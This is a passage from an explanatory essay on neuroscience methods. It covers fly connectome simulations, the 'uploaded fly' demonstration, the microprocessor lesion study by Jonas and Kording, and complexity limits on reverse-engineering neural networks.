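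In rats the ring was only a way of drawing the theory, because neighbouring neurons do not represent neighbouring headings, but in flies researchers could see it. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman imaged the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the brain, while flies walked on a ball. They saw a single bump of activity that moved around the doughnut as the fly turned and persisted in darkness. Two years later Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to create a second bump elsewhere on the doughnut. The original bump disappeared, as it should if all positions compete.

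A ring of eight neurons, each either on or off, shows how this works. At every step, each active neuron adds 2 to its own input and to that of its two neighbours, and subtracts 1 from the input of all eight. A neuron is on at the next step if its total is above zero. Suppose neurons 3, 4 and 5 are on:

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State now | off | off | on | on | on | off | off | off |
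| Total while the fly stands still | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Total while the fly turns | −3 | −3 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | −3 | −3 |

While the fly stands still, the same three neurons stay on without any outside signal. Any three neighbouring neurons can do this, so this ring can store eight headings. The fly's neurons have graded activity and can also represent headings in between. To move the bump, the circuit has to make the connections lopsided. In the bottom row, each active neuron adds 4 to its higher-numbered neighbour and nothing to its lower-numbered one. The bump moves to neurons 4, 5 and 6, and stays there once the contributions return to 2.

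The fly achieves this with separate cells. The compass neurons send their activity to a neighbouring structure, where two groups of neurons receive it and return it to the ring slightly displaced, one group clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The two groups balance while the fly walks straight, but when it turns, one becomes more active and pushes the bump round. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues, 2021) maps the connections among all these cells. The resulting decomposition has cells that store the heading, cells that shift it and cells that supply the inhibition. None of these groups could keep a heading up to date alone, but each has its own function.

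The wiring diagram deserves only part of the credit for explaining the fly's sense of direction. Seung himself points out in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (2024) that wiring explained this sense only after physiologists had found it. The diagram has since yielded new predictions about this internal compass. *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation* traced which parts of the eye send it signals, and predicted that one type of input neuron would respond to tall strips of the visual field and another to smaller patches. Imaging in living flies confirmed this. The strips were about 76 degrees high and 31 wide, and the patches about 59 by 30.

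As a harder test, Seung tried to predict what neurons do before anyone had recorded from them. He chose Dm3, a group of cells in the fly's visual system whose branches point in three directions. The cells that supply most of their input each correspond to one facet of the compound eye, so he could plot which facets feed each Dm3 cell. A typical cell received strong input from three facets in a row, so he predicted that Dm3 cells would respond best to lines or edges at the angle of that row. According to *Connectomes*, later recordings in living flies confirmed this. The prediction needed little beyond the map because the cells' positions alone determine which facets can excite them, but most questions about a brain depend on more than geometry.

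### Simulating taste and grooming

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated the whole fly brain with a deliberately crude model. Each of its 127,400 neurons has a voltage that drifts back to a resting value. A pulse from one neuron pushes the voltage of its targets up or down in proportion to the number of synapses between them, and a neuron that reaches a threshold sends its own pulse. All neurons are silent until the researchers activate some of them. Every value except the effect of a single synapse came from the wiring diagram or earlier work.

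The researchers first activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. MN9 became active in every run of the simulation. When the researchers shuffled the connection weights at random, MN9 became active in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

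To find the circuit in between, they activated and silenced the 200 most responsive neurons one at a time. Forty-seven neurons responded to sugar and could each activate MN9 alone, and silencing any one of 14 of them weakened MN9's response by at least a fifth. Silencing had the largest effect when the sugar signal was weak, which suggests that a strong signal can take several routes.

The team then tested the model on live flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift it, and ten did. Of the 95 types predicted not to, four did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, but this figure overstates its success because only 14 types lifted the proboscis, so predicting no effect every time would have been right for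 about 87 per cent. A fairer measure is that the model found ten of those 14 types with one false positive. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 per cent were correct, as were 84 per cent of those outside this screen.

Some of the model's predictions were surprising. Other researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, though not enough to stop a response to strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both results. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same neuron in a grooming circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 would activate that neuron strongly, and imaging confirmed this. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons blocked the effect of the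 other group. A direct connection can therefore have little effect in the fly, as many do in the worm. Here the rest of the wiring offers an explanation, although nobody has yet tested it by silencing the three neurons in a fly.

The model's mistakes can also be explained. A neuron type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting an inhibitor. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons are silent at rest, so there is no inhibition for Phantom to remove. Another type, Usnea, had no role in the model, but flies need it to respond to sugar. The researchers reduced the activity of a gene that neurons use to make peptides, in Usnea alone. This had the same effect as silencing Usnea, so it probably signals by peptide. Bargmann and Marder had warned about both kinds of omission.

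Researchers have used the same approach on movement. *Connectomes* describes how they simulated the male nerve cord and traced a walking rhythm to a circuit of three neurons. The simulation also predicted that DNb08, a neuron nobody had tested, would produce its own rhythm. When the researchers activated DNb08 in flies, the legs moved rhythmically, but not as they do in walking.

Researchers can remove or activate the feeding, grooming and walking circuits, which are small parts of a large brain, with predictable results. These circuits are not all separate. In the taste simulation, sugar activated 377 neurons and water 391, with 250 in common, while sugar and bitter tastes shared only two. A fly should accept both sugar and water and reject what is bitter, so the division follows how the fly responds to a taste more closely than which substance it detects. An investigator who had started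 with one module per taste would have had to revise the list.

### Fifty models of one visual system

Shiu's team assumed that every synapse has the same strength. Where that assumption is too crude, researchers can leave the strengths open and choose values that let the circuit perform its function. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) did this for the part of the visual system that detects motion, in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, arranged in columns that repeat behind the facets of the eye. They assumed that all neurons of a type have the same properties and that synapses between the same two types have the same strength, which left 734 unknown numbers instead of more than a million. They set these by training the network to estimate how things move in film clips, without using any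 recordings of neural activity.

The team trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond mainly to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. The median response of the ten models was correct for all 32 types whose preference experimenters had established. The models also correctly predicted that the neurons called T4 and T5 respond to the direction of motion, and that the neurons supplying them do not. The modellers could have unintentionally favoured these results because they were already known. Checking their suggestion that five other types also detect motion will be a stricter test.

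The models also reproduced the known mechanism. One kind of T4 cell, which responds to bright edges moving upwards, receives fast excitation from the centre of its patch of the visual field and slower inhibition from just above. An edge moving up reaches the centre first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down reaches the inhibitory side first, so the slower inhibition arrives with the excitation and cancels most of it.

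The researchers also tested what the wiring and the training each contributed. Models with the real wiring but random values for the 734 unknowns still predicted most preferences for brighter or dimmer light correctly, but they predicted direction poorly. Models trained on the task but given only a list of which types connect to which did poorly on both. Predicting both well therefore required the detailed wiring and training on the task.

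They still did not determine the mechanism. Across the 50 models, the T4 cell that should prefer upward motion did so in one cluster, preferred downward motion in another, and had no preference in a third. The average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively, so a model could get the direction wrong and perform almost as well. In the downward cluster, Mi4 and Mi9, two inhibitory cell types that provide input to T4 from opposite sides, had swapped roles. This is degeneracy like that in the lobster simulations, but with identical wiring. Recording T4's preferred direction in a fly is enough to rule out the wrong models and establish the roles of Mi4 and Mi9.

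The same study bears on whether a full account of a brain would be too large to grasp. Because the visual system is repetitive, 64 cell types can describe more than 45,000 neurons, much as Simon's repeated blocks of letters shortened the description of his grid. Lappalainen and colleagues tried to shorten the description further by merging types. Treating the four kinds of T4 as one type and the four kinds of T5 as another did not make the predictions worse, but reducing all the cells to one excitatory, one inhibitory and one mixed type made them about as bad as those of the untrained models. The short description therefore still needs dozens of parts. It also covers only one job of one region, and the fly's central brain has much less repetition.

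### Small circuits in the whole brain's wiring

These studies all began with a behaviour or a sense that someone had chosen. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, looked for parts without choosing a function first. They treated the brain as a linear system:

Activity at the next step = W × activity now

W is a table with a row and a column for each neuron. Each entry is the number of synapses from one neuron to another, positive if they excite and negative if they inhibit, multiplied by a constant. Some patterns of activity, called eigenvectors, keep their shape from step to step and are only multiplied by a fixed number, the eigenvalue. In the second toy network described at the start, the sum and the difference of A and B were eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1. Patterns with the largest eigenvalues last longest, so they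 should have the most influence on the brain's activity.

In the toy network, each pattern involved every unit. In the fly, the strongest patterns are concentrated in very few neurons. Pospisil and colleagues counted how many neurons account for three-quarters of each pattern:

| Patterns, in order of strength | Typical number of neurons | Share of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | About 50 | Under 0.05% |
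| 10 to 100 | About 500 | Under 0.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | About 1,500 | Under 1.25% |

The strongest pattern consists mainly of four types of neuron that inhibit one another. In a simulation, these neurons compared motion seen by the left eye with motion seen by the right, a function another research group had recently proposed for them. The 45th pattern consists of neurons that carry visual information to the compass and all inhibit one another. When the researchers gave one of them a slightly stronger input, it silenced the rest, so the circuit may select which part of the scene the compass uses.

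Stimulating one of these circuits had little effect on neurons outside it, and Pospisil's team conclude that the fly's brain is a large collection of small circuits that work mostly independently. This would make it nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. But some of that independence would appear in any linear system, where activity that starts in one of these patterns stays in it, however tangled the connections are. The finding specific to the fly's wiring is that each strong pattern occupies so few neurons, which need not be true of a tangled network.

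The patterns' independence is also limited. The ten strongest hardly overlap with others, but most of the rest tend to occur with at least one other. The thousandth pattern is still about a tenth as strong as the first, so a full account would need a great many of them. Only about 10 per cent of the top thousand lie within a single brain region, so searching for parts one region at a time would miss the rest.

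More importantly, nobody has measured the activity of these circuits. The analysis assumes that synapse counts measure connection strength, that effects add up linearly and that every neuron receives independent random input. The last assumption does not hold in a walking fly, because signals about walking reach most of its brain and could drive many circuits at once. In other analyses of the same map, researchers stress that short paths connect almost any two neurons. These paths may carry little influence, and only experiments can show how much. Pospisil and colleagues therefore present the patterns as hypotheses.

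They also propose a way to test them. As in the worm, the activity of two neurons, X and Y, may rise and fall together only because a third neuron drives both, so the experimenters would stimulate X with a laser that flickers at random. The third neuron can't follow the flicker unless X passes it on, so any trace of the flicker in Y must have come through X. If a flash raises X's activity by 2 units and Y's by 1, the effect of X on Y is 0.5. Testing all ten billion possible pairs would take far too long, but only about one pair in 10,000 has a synapse. In simulations, assuming that unconnected pairs don't affect each other directly reduced the error at least tenfold for the same amount of data.

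A map that joins a fly's brain to its nerve cord suggests a division of labour at a larger scale. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* reports that motor neurons, and the cells that control hormones and internal organs, receive most of their influence from sensory cells in the same part of the body. Long-range neurons link these local loops into groups, each related to a kind of behaviour. This division of labour is inferred from anatomy, and it fits the loose sense of "module" but not the strict one, since a single long-range neuron can often influence several parts of the body.

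### Similar wiring, different responses

Currier and Clandinin (2025) tested such inferences in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*. They measured the responses of 43 types of visual neuron and compared them with predictions from the wiring. The predictions were good for which angle of line a neuron prefers, the property Seung had chosen, but surprisingly poor for how large an area of the visual field a neuron responds to. Neurons with wide branches would be expected to respond to a wide area, but often did not.

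*Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics* (Currier, 2025) also reports that cell types with similar responses tend to have similar wiring, but types with similar wiring do not reliably have similar responses. Both can be true. Suppose 100 pairs of cell types have similar wiring, and 20 of those pairs are the only ones that respond alike. Every pair that responds alike then has similar wiring, but predicting similar responses from similar wiring would be wrong for 80 of the 100 pairs.

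One cause seems to be that synapse counts understate the importance of strong connections. Summing a neuron's inputs in proportion to their synapse counts described its response poorly, because the few strongest inputs had more influence than their share. This matters more for the taste model and the whole-brain analysis, which both took strength to be proportional to the count, than for the 50 visual models, where training could adjust the strength of each type of connection. Correcting for this could make the brain look more decomposable, because the weak links between circuits would matter even less. For example, if influence grew with the square of the count, a connection with 40 synapses would be a hundred times as strong as one with 4, rather than ten times. But the correction might also change which circuits appear dominant.

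Thomas Clandinin told The Transmitter that simulations based on wiring give a sketch of what a region does, and compared them to a pointillist painting, in which a viewer learns little from a single dot. That seems right for receptive fields, but it is too pessimistic for feeding and walking, where researchers predicted the effects of particular neurons and then confirmed them.

### The "uploaded" fly

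In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a simulated fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. Company representatives said they had uploaded a fly.

The company's later account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), is more modest. The brain was Shiu's model (Philip Shiu is now the company's head of engineering), with the visual model from Lappalainen's team attached. The body was an existing simulation whose walking controllers had already learned to imitate real flies. A fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands out of the brain. The team used the activity of a few of these to direct the controllers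 to walk, turn or groom, and chose by hand how strongly each neuron affected the movement. The visual model's activity had little influence on what the fly did, and the company calls it "decorative". Eon Systems also says that the demonstration does not prove that wiring alone can reproduce the fly's behaviour.

About two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington responded with the "digital sphinx", the simulated fly that walks with a worm's connectome for a brain. According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the body sent sensory signals into the worm network. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to train a separate artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. A worm has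 no legs, so its wiring can't contain a program for using them.

The trained stage in between can produce most of the walking itself. A walking fly moves its legs in two alternating groups of three. If any signal in the network rises and falls regularly, whatever its source, the trained stage can learn to pass it unchanged to one group and reversed to the other. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist outside the project, told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons provide enough varied activity for this. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies convincingly without a connectome. Its designers trained an ordinary artificial network to copy the movements of real flies.

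To credit realistic behaviour to the fly's wiring, a modeller therefore has to show that the behaviour gets worse when the same body and training are combined with scrambled wiring or another animal's wiring. By this standard, some parts of Eon's demonstration are better supported than others. Its fly eats when simulated sugar activates MN9. In the taste model, sugar almost never activated MN9 when the weights were shuffled, so the decision to eat probably depends on the fly's wiring. But the leg movements come from controllers that could already produce walking before anyone attached a brain.

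Even a model that passed such a test could produce the right behaviour through the wrong mechanism, as the visual models with reversed T4 cells nearly did. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* therefore recommends comparing activity in the simulated brain with recordings from flies, for example in the compass. In a living fly, the compass's bump of activity stays in place when the lights go out and moves when the fly turns. A simulated brain should do the same without being trained to.

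## Could the methods of neuroscience explain a chip that engineers already understand?

Researchers who explain part of a fly's brain can test their predictions, but they have no known answer to compare their explanation with. They can check their methods by applying them to a machine whose parts engineers already understand.

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined biologists studying a radio the way they study cells. They would obtain many identical radios, shoot them with metal particles at close range, and note which damaged component went with which fault. This would give them a list of important components, but they still couldn't repair a broken radio, which was his test of understanding. An engineer could, using a diagram that shows what each component does to the signal.

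A radio is much simpler than a nervous system, so Jonas and Kording carried out a real version of the experiment on a computer chip (*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, 2017).

### How the chip works

The chip was the MOS 6502, a processor from 1975 that ran the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had photographed the silicon of several chips under a microscope and worked out how the processor's 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulator gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

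A transistor is a switch with three terminals. The voltage at one terminal determines whether current can flow between the other two. A few transistors make a logic gate, which combines signals that are either 1 (high voltage) or 0 (low voltage). In a NAND gate, for example, two transistors in a row connect the output wire to ground. The wire stays at 1 unless both transistors are on, in which case it drops to 0.

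Several gates make a one-bit adder, which adds two binary digits and any digit carried from the previous column. A row of eight adders can add two bytes, or eight-digit binary numbers, by passing carries along as people do on paper. When the row adds 3 (011) and 1 (001), the first adder outputs 0 and carries 1, the second does the same, and the third outputs 1. The result is 100, or 4.

The adders belong to the arithmetic logic unit, which does the chip's calculations. Registers store the numbers the processor is working on, one byte each. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, such as "add these two registers", and a decoder turns it into signals that switch the right modules on and off. Then the processor fetches the next instruction. A game is a list of such instructions, stored outside the processor, so no part of the processor is dedicated to any one game.

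This explanation includes little about individual transistors, just as a neuroscientist can discuss the hippocampus without listing its neurons. Most computer science students learn this explanation, so Jonas and Kording knew what a good answer would be.

The "behaviours" they studied were the opening seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and had no working game controls.

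### What each method found

Jonas and Kording had a perfect wiring diagram of the chip, which is what researchers want for the brain. They took an algorithm they had developed for brain wiring, which groups cells by their connections, and ran it on the part of the chip that contains three of the registers. One group of transistors stored values in step with the chip's clock, two mostly turned 1s into 0s and 0s into 1s, and another controlled when the registers could use the wires that carry data. Jonas and Kording call this result superficially impressive, since the chip has only one physical type of transistor and the groups don't explain how the processor works. That seems a little harsh, because the groups do have different jobs, although someone who had never heard of clocks and registers would struggle to identify those jobs.

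Next they damaged the transistors one at a time. Each "lesion" forced one transistor to stay on, and they counted a game as lost if the system failed to draw the game's first frame.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No game lost | 1,565 | 45% |
| One game lost | 186 | 5% |
| Two games lost | 200 | 6% |
| All three games lost | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts, which match those in the preprint, add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

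The 186 transistors in the second row are the tempting ones. If a lesion stops Donkey Kong and leaves the other games running, a researcher might announce the discovery of a Donkey Kong transistor. The NAND gate shows what is wrong with this. Suppose the transistor for input A is stuck on:

| Input A | Input B | Normal output | Output with A's transistor stuck on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
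| 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gate now gives a wrong output for only one of its four inputs. If that input occurs when Donkey Kong starts but never when the other two games do, the lesion will stop only Donkey Kong. But the transistor is just half of a NAND gate. A fourth game that used the same input could also fail, and an updated Donkey Kong that avoided that input would run normally on the damaged chip.

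If removing one transistor stopped only Donkey Kong and removing another stopped only Space Invaders, the two would form a double dissociation. A neurologist would be right to infer that the transistors do different things, but wrong to infer that one is for Donkey Kong and the other for Space Invaders. In the preprint of Jonas and Kording's *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2016), the tempting conclusion was that such transistors are "uniquely responsible" for a game. The published version changed this to "uniquely necessary", which is correct for the three games tested but is a much weaker claim.

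The researchers then looked for tuning, using the method that identified neurons that fire most for one direction of reach. They treated each switch from off to on as a pulse and compared each transistor's pulse rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Jonas and Kording show five of them, none of which is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. They suspect that the tuning reflects different stages of the game. For example, if a game clears the screen before drawing anything, the transistors that are active during the clearing will seem tuned to dark pixels.

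Correlations between pairs of transistors were also misleading. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were only weakly correlated, which suggests that the transistors work independently. Yet a model that assumed independence was badly wrong about how many would switch on together. To see how this can happen, suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 at random, and C is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, as in the sum that an adder computes when nothing is carried. Any two of the three are uncorrelated, but the number that are 1 is always zero or two. If all three were independent, it would be one or three half the time. Neuroscientists have found weak pairwise correlations alongside strong joint activity in nervous systems, and have hoped this would help them learn how neurons interact. The chip produces a similar pattern from very simple interactions.

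To imitate brain scans and electrodes that record many cells at once, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching of neighbouring transistors. The averages looked much like brain signals, with different rhythms in different places. Their power also fell with frequency in roughly the way some neuroscientists take as evidence that a brain is poised between order and disorder. In the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation.

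They used the same averages to test Granger causality. Signal X Granger-causes signal Y if the pasts of X and Y together predict Y better than the past of Y alone. The analysis correctly indicated that the decoder influences the status bits (which record facts about the latest result, such as whether it was zero) and that the registers influence the accumulator, which stores the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Someone who didn't know the chip could not have told which findings were correct.

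Finally, they recorded every transistor at once and looked for a few patterns that could summarise all the activity. They chose six because that number gave the most interpretable results, then compared the patterns with 25 known signals. Two patterns followed the clock, and another followed the signal that switches the processor between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important. But finding the clock reveals little about how work is divided among the chip's parts, because it reaches the whole chip, much as signals about running reach most of a fly's brain.

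### What the failure implies

The chip's designers built it with modules, so the failure to find them shows that these analyses can miss modules that exist, even with complete recordings and a perfect wiring diagram. Such a failure therefore can't be evidence that a system lacks modules. This supports the second reading of "resist", in which the parts exist and the methods miss them.

The chip result also weakens the inference that a brain lacks modules because these methods fail to find them. Suppose the methods fail on every system that lacks modules and on nine out of ten that have them. If a brain seemed equally likely beforehand to be either kind, a failure would raise the probability that it lacks modules from 50 per cent to only about 53. These failure rates are hypothetical, and one chip isn't enough to estimate the true ones. The chip also isn't evidence that brains have modules.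 Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* makes this point about hierarchy, noting that an engineer could describe each of the chip's modules in turn and use the wiring to assemble a full account, but that nobody knows whether a brain can be summarised in that way.

The failure was also less complete than its reputation suggests. The wiring analysis grouped transistors by role, some of the Granger results were right, and the summary patterns included the clock. Jonas and Kording judged the methods against a full account of how the processor computes, from transistors up to instructions. They accept that damaging a larger part, such as the console's whole graphics chip, might reveal a rough division of functions, but they don't count that as understanding. In Bechtel and Richardson's terms, it would be a reasonable first step towards decomposition.

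Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, draws a much stronger conclusion, arguing that if a small chip resists interpretation even when we have complete knowledge of it, a language model as large as GPT-3 must too. But engineers understand the chip completely, so it does not resist interpretation. Seol also faults Granger causality for never recovering the chip's functional blocks. Jonas and Kording had chosen their recording sites inside known blocks, so their analysis did not test whether the method could find them.

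### Is the comparison fair?

When Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop, some people in the audience said they had once had the same idea, while others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*.

One objection is that a chip is more fragile than a brain. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski told Science News that brains have a great deal of redundancy, so other circuits can take over when one fails. The 6502 has very little, and almost half of its transistors are essential to all three games. Jonas and Kording reply that damaging a single neuron in a simpler animal, such as a worm or a fly, can also change its behaviour markedly. The chip's fragility probably explains why so many lesions stopped all three games. But in a redundant system, lesions can make a part that does important work seem dispensable,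 as the mouse's premotor cortex showed.

Sejnowski's more serious objection is that a processor can run any program, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware", because learning changes the connections. No lesion could have located Donkey Kong in the processor, since the game is stored elsewhere. But an animal's learned skills are stored in its nervous system, so damage might remove one skill and little else. The "Donkey Kong transistor" example therefore overstates the risk of misreading lesion studies. The risk is still real, because brains also have circuits that serve many tasks, and damage to one of those could look specific if researchers tested only a few tasks.

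Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect any of their methods to be more meaningful on brains than on the processor. The selective effects of silencing a monkey's face patch or its visual area MT suggest this is too pessimistic. The researchers in those experiments chose tasks that differed in one respect and compared the silenced region with others.

The three games were a poor set of behaviours for this purpose. Each uses many of the processor's operations, and all three use the operations needed to start up and draw a picture. Jonas and Kording chose them as the chip's equivalent of natural behaviour, but acknowledge that the lesions could have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. If one short program only added numbers and another only copied them, transistors whose failure stopped the first but not the second would probably belong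 to the adder or to the circuits that control it. Researchers use the same logic when they locate the language network by comparing sentences with made-up words. Jonas and Kording answer that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to find a behaviour that requires only one aspect of the brain. That is true, but a comparison between two tasks only has to exclude most of what they share.

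In practice, researchers also have hypotheses and follow up their results. Someone who found a transistor that seemed specific to Donkey Kong would presumably test it on a fourth game. Jonas and Kording applied each analysis in its standard form and did not use the results to design another experiment. They describe their study as a check on the "naïve use" of these methods, and add that they could have searched for adders if they had known the processor contained them. Research on the fly's compass went much like that, since theorists had proposed a ring attractor long before anyone saw one.

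The chip's history supports the objection. The Visual6502 group recovered the complete wiring from photographs of a physical chip, using software and human judgement to recognise circuit structures. They knew what transistors look like and how engineers arrange them. A neuroscientist starts with less knowledge of this kind, because nobody designed the brain and no textbook lists its standard components.

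The study is a good test of several popular analyses, but not of neuroscience as a whole. Jonas told Science News that it should discourage people from collecting large datasets without testable theories. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who was sympathetic to the study, agreed that some large datasets would be useful and others a waste.

### Better results on the same chip

Kording later returned to the 6502 to ask the narrower question of whether recordings can reveal which transistors affect which others. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022), Wang and Kording first found the true answers by altering each transistor that behaved differently from the rest and noting which others changed within the next half-cycle of the clock. They needed to do this because the wiring diagram doesn't show the direction of influence. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data*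 (2024), a survey of test cases for such methods, likewise notes that the chip's physical connections are not enough to determine its causal ones.

The experiment also showed that the effect of altering a part can depend on timing. Altering transistor 452 changed many other transistors at one point in a game, but very few at two earlier points. Altering transistor 134 changed nothing when the researchers tested it, although it is wired to others. Silberstein and Chemero see this kind of context dependence as a threat to decomposition, but here it occurs in a thoroughly modular machine. The decomposition still holds because it describes what each module does with its inputs, including the control signals.

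Wang and Kording then trained an artificial network to recognise causal pairs from recordings alone. It learned from half of the transistors while the chip ran Donkey Kong, and they tested it on the other half at different times. They scored it by average precision, which measures how many of a method's highly ranked pairs are truly causal, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Game | Correlation | Granger causality | Trained network |
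|---|---|---|---|
| Donkey Kong | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Pitfall | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Space Invaders | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

The standard methods score badly partly because causal pairs are rare. In one stretch of a game, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causal. A method that detected 80 per cent of the causal pairs and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest would report 240 causal pairs and 1,785 false ones, so only 12 per cent of its discoveries would be true. Direct connections are also rare in brains, so a method with a low error rate for each pair can still produce a map that is mostly wrong.

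The trained network did much better, and it worked on two games it had never encountered. Recordings of the chip therefore contain more information about causes than the usual analyses extract. But the network needed thousands of known answers from the same kind of system. Stimulation experiments could supply some of these for the worm, but there is no comparable source for the human brain. Wang and Kording also tried their approach on simulated brain scans. It did very well on simulations like those it had trained on, but less well on some that were very different. Someone with a correct list of which transistor affects which would still have to find the groups that make up the adder, the registers and the decoder, and work out what each group does.

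### What should count as passing the test?

Researchers can test their methods on systems other than chips whose workings are already known. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends such tests for tinnitus research and suggests that even trivial systems could be useful. Researchers must also decide what a method has to recover. The 6502 simulator reproduces every voltage, but it is no easier to understand than the chip. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), written partly in response to Lazebnik and to Jonas and Kording, therefore requires a summary to be economical as well as accurate. "This circuit adds two bytes" meets both requirements because it replaces a long list of transistors and predicts the output for all 65,536 pairs of bytes.

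Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, prefers trained networks to chips as test systems. The units in these networks resemble neurons more than transistors do, and researchers can still record and alter everything. Lindsay regards it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. A researcher who already knows the answer may steer the analysis towards it without noticing, and a test built around a tidy known mechanism favours methods that find only tidy mechanisms.

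When the right answer isn't known, a finding can be tested by whether it predicts the result of a new experiment. Lindsay's example is a network that identifies handwritten digits in noisy images. Suppose an analysis separates the network's activity into patterns related to the digit and patterns related to the noise. If that separation is right, removing the noise patterns should make the network more accurate. Lindsay would rank a method lowest if nobody can interpret its results, higher if the results suggest an experiment, and highest if the experiment confirms them. Lindsay would also choose the methods and networks beforehand and publish every outcome, so that researchers can't report only the successes.

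The claim about the Donkey Kong transistor would have failed this standard once someone tried enough other programs. The standard is less reliable when two different mechanisms predict the same result, as with the small networks that computed "exclusive or". In those cases, a system with a known design is still the better test, because researchers can check the mechanism itself.

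## Is finding mechanisms hard in principle?

Better methods might find the parts of the microprocessor that the standard analyses missed. But critics make two arguments that no improvement in tools will make a large network fully explicable. One is that the search for its mechanisms would take too long, even with complete recordings. The other is that the finished explanation would be too long for anyone to use.

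### Counting the experiments

If the worm's neurons all acted independently, researchers could learn what each one contributes by silencing it, which would take 302 experiments. But silencing one neuron at a time misses the contributions of neurons that can compensate for each other. Testing every pair would take 45,451 experiments, and testing every possible combination would take 2³⁰², or about 8 × 10⁹⁰, far more than any laboratory could run.

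A huge number of possibilities does not by itself make a search hard. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, gives the example of finding the shortest route on a road map. If 20 towns all have direct roads to one another, about 17 quadrillion routes lead from one given town to another without passing through any town twice. A standard algorithm finds the shortest in a few hundred steps, because once it has found the shortest route to a town, it can ignore all longer routes there. A similar shortcut might exist for finding mechanisms.

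### What the proofs rule out

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is NP-hard if such a method for it would also yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, including thousands in scheduling, packing and routing. Nearly all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems are not tractable.

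Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied simple networks made of layers of units, each layer feeding the next. Large language models contain blocks of this kind. A *sufficient circuit* for an input is a set of units that would give the same output as the whole network on that input if all the others were removed. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, given a trained network, an input and a number *u*, it is NP-hard to decide whether the network has a sufficient circuit of at most *u* units for that input.

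Their proof turns a known NP-hard puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide, from a list of who knows whom at a party, whether there is a group of a given size, say ten guests, who all know one another. The network has one unit for each guest, one for each pair who know each other, and two more, so a party with 100 guests and 1,000 such pairs gives 1,102 units. The network has a sufficient circuit of at most 57 units (ten guests, the 45 pairs among them, and the two extra units) exactly when ten guests all know one another. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

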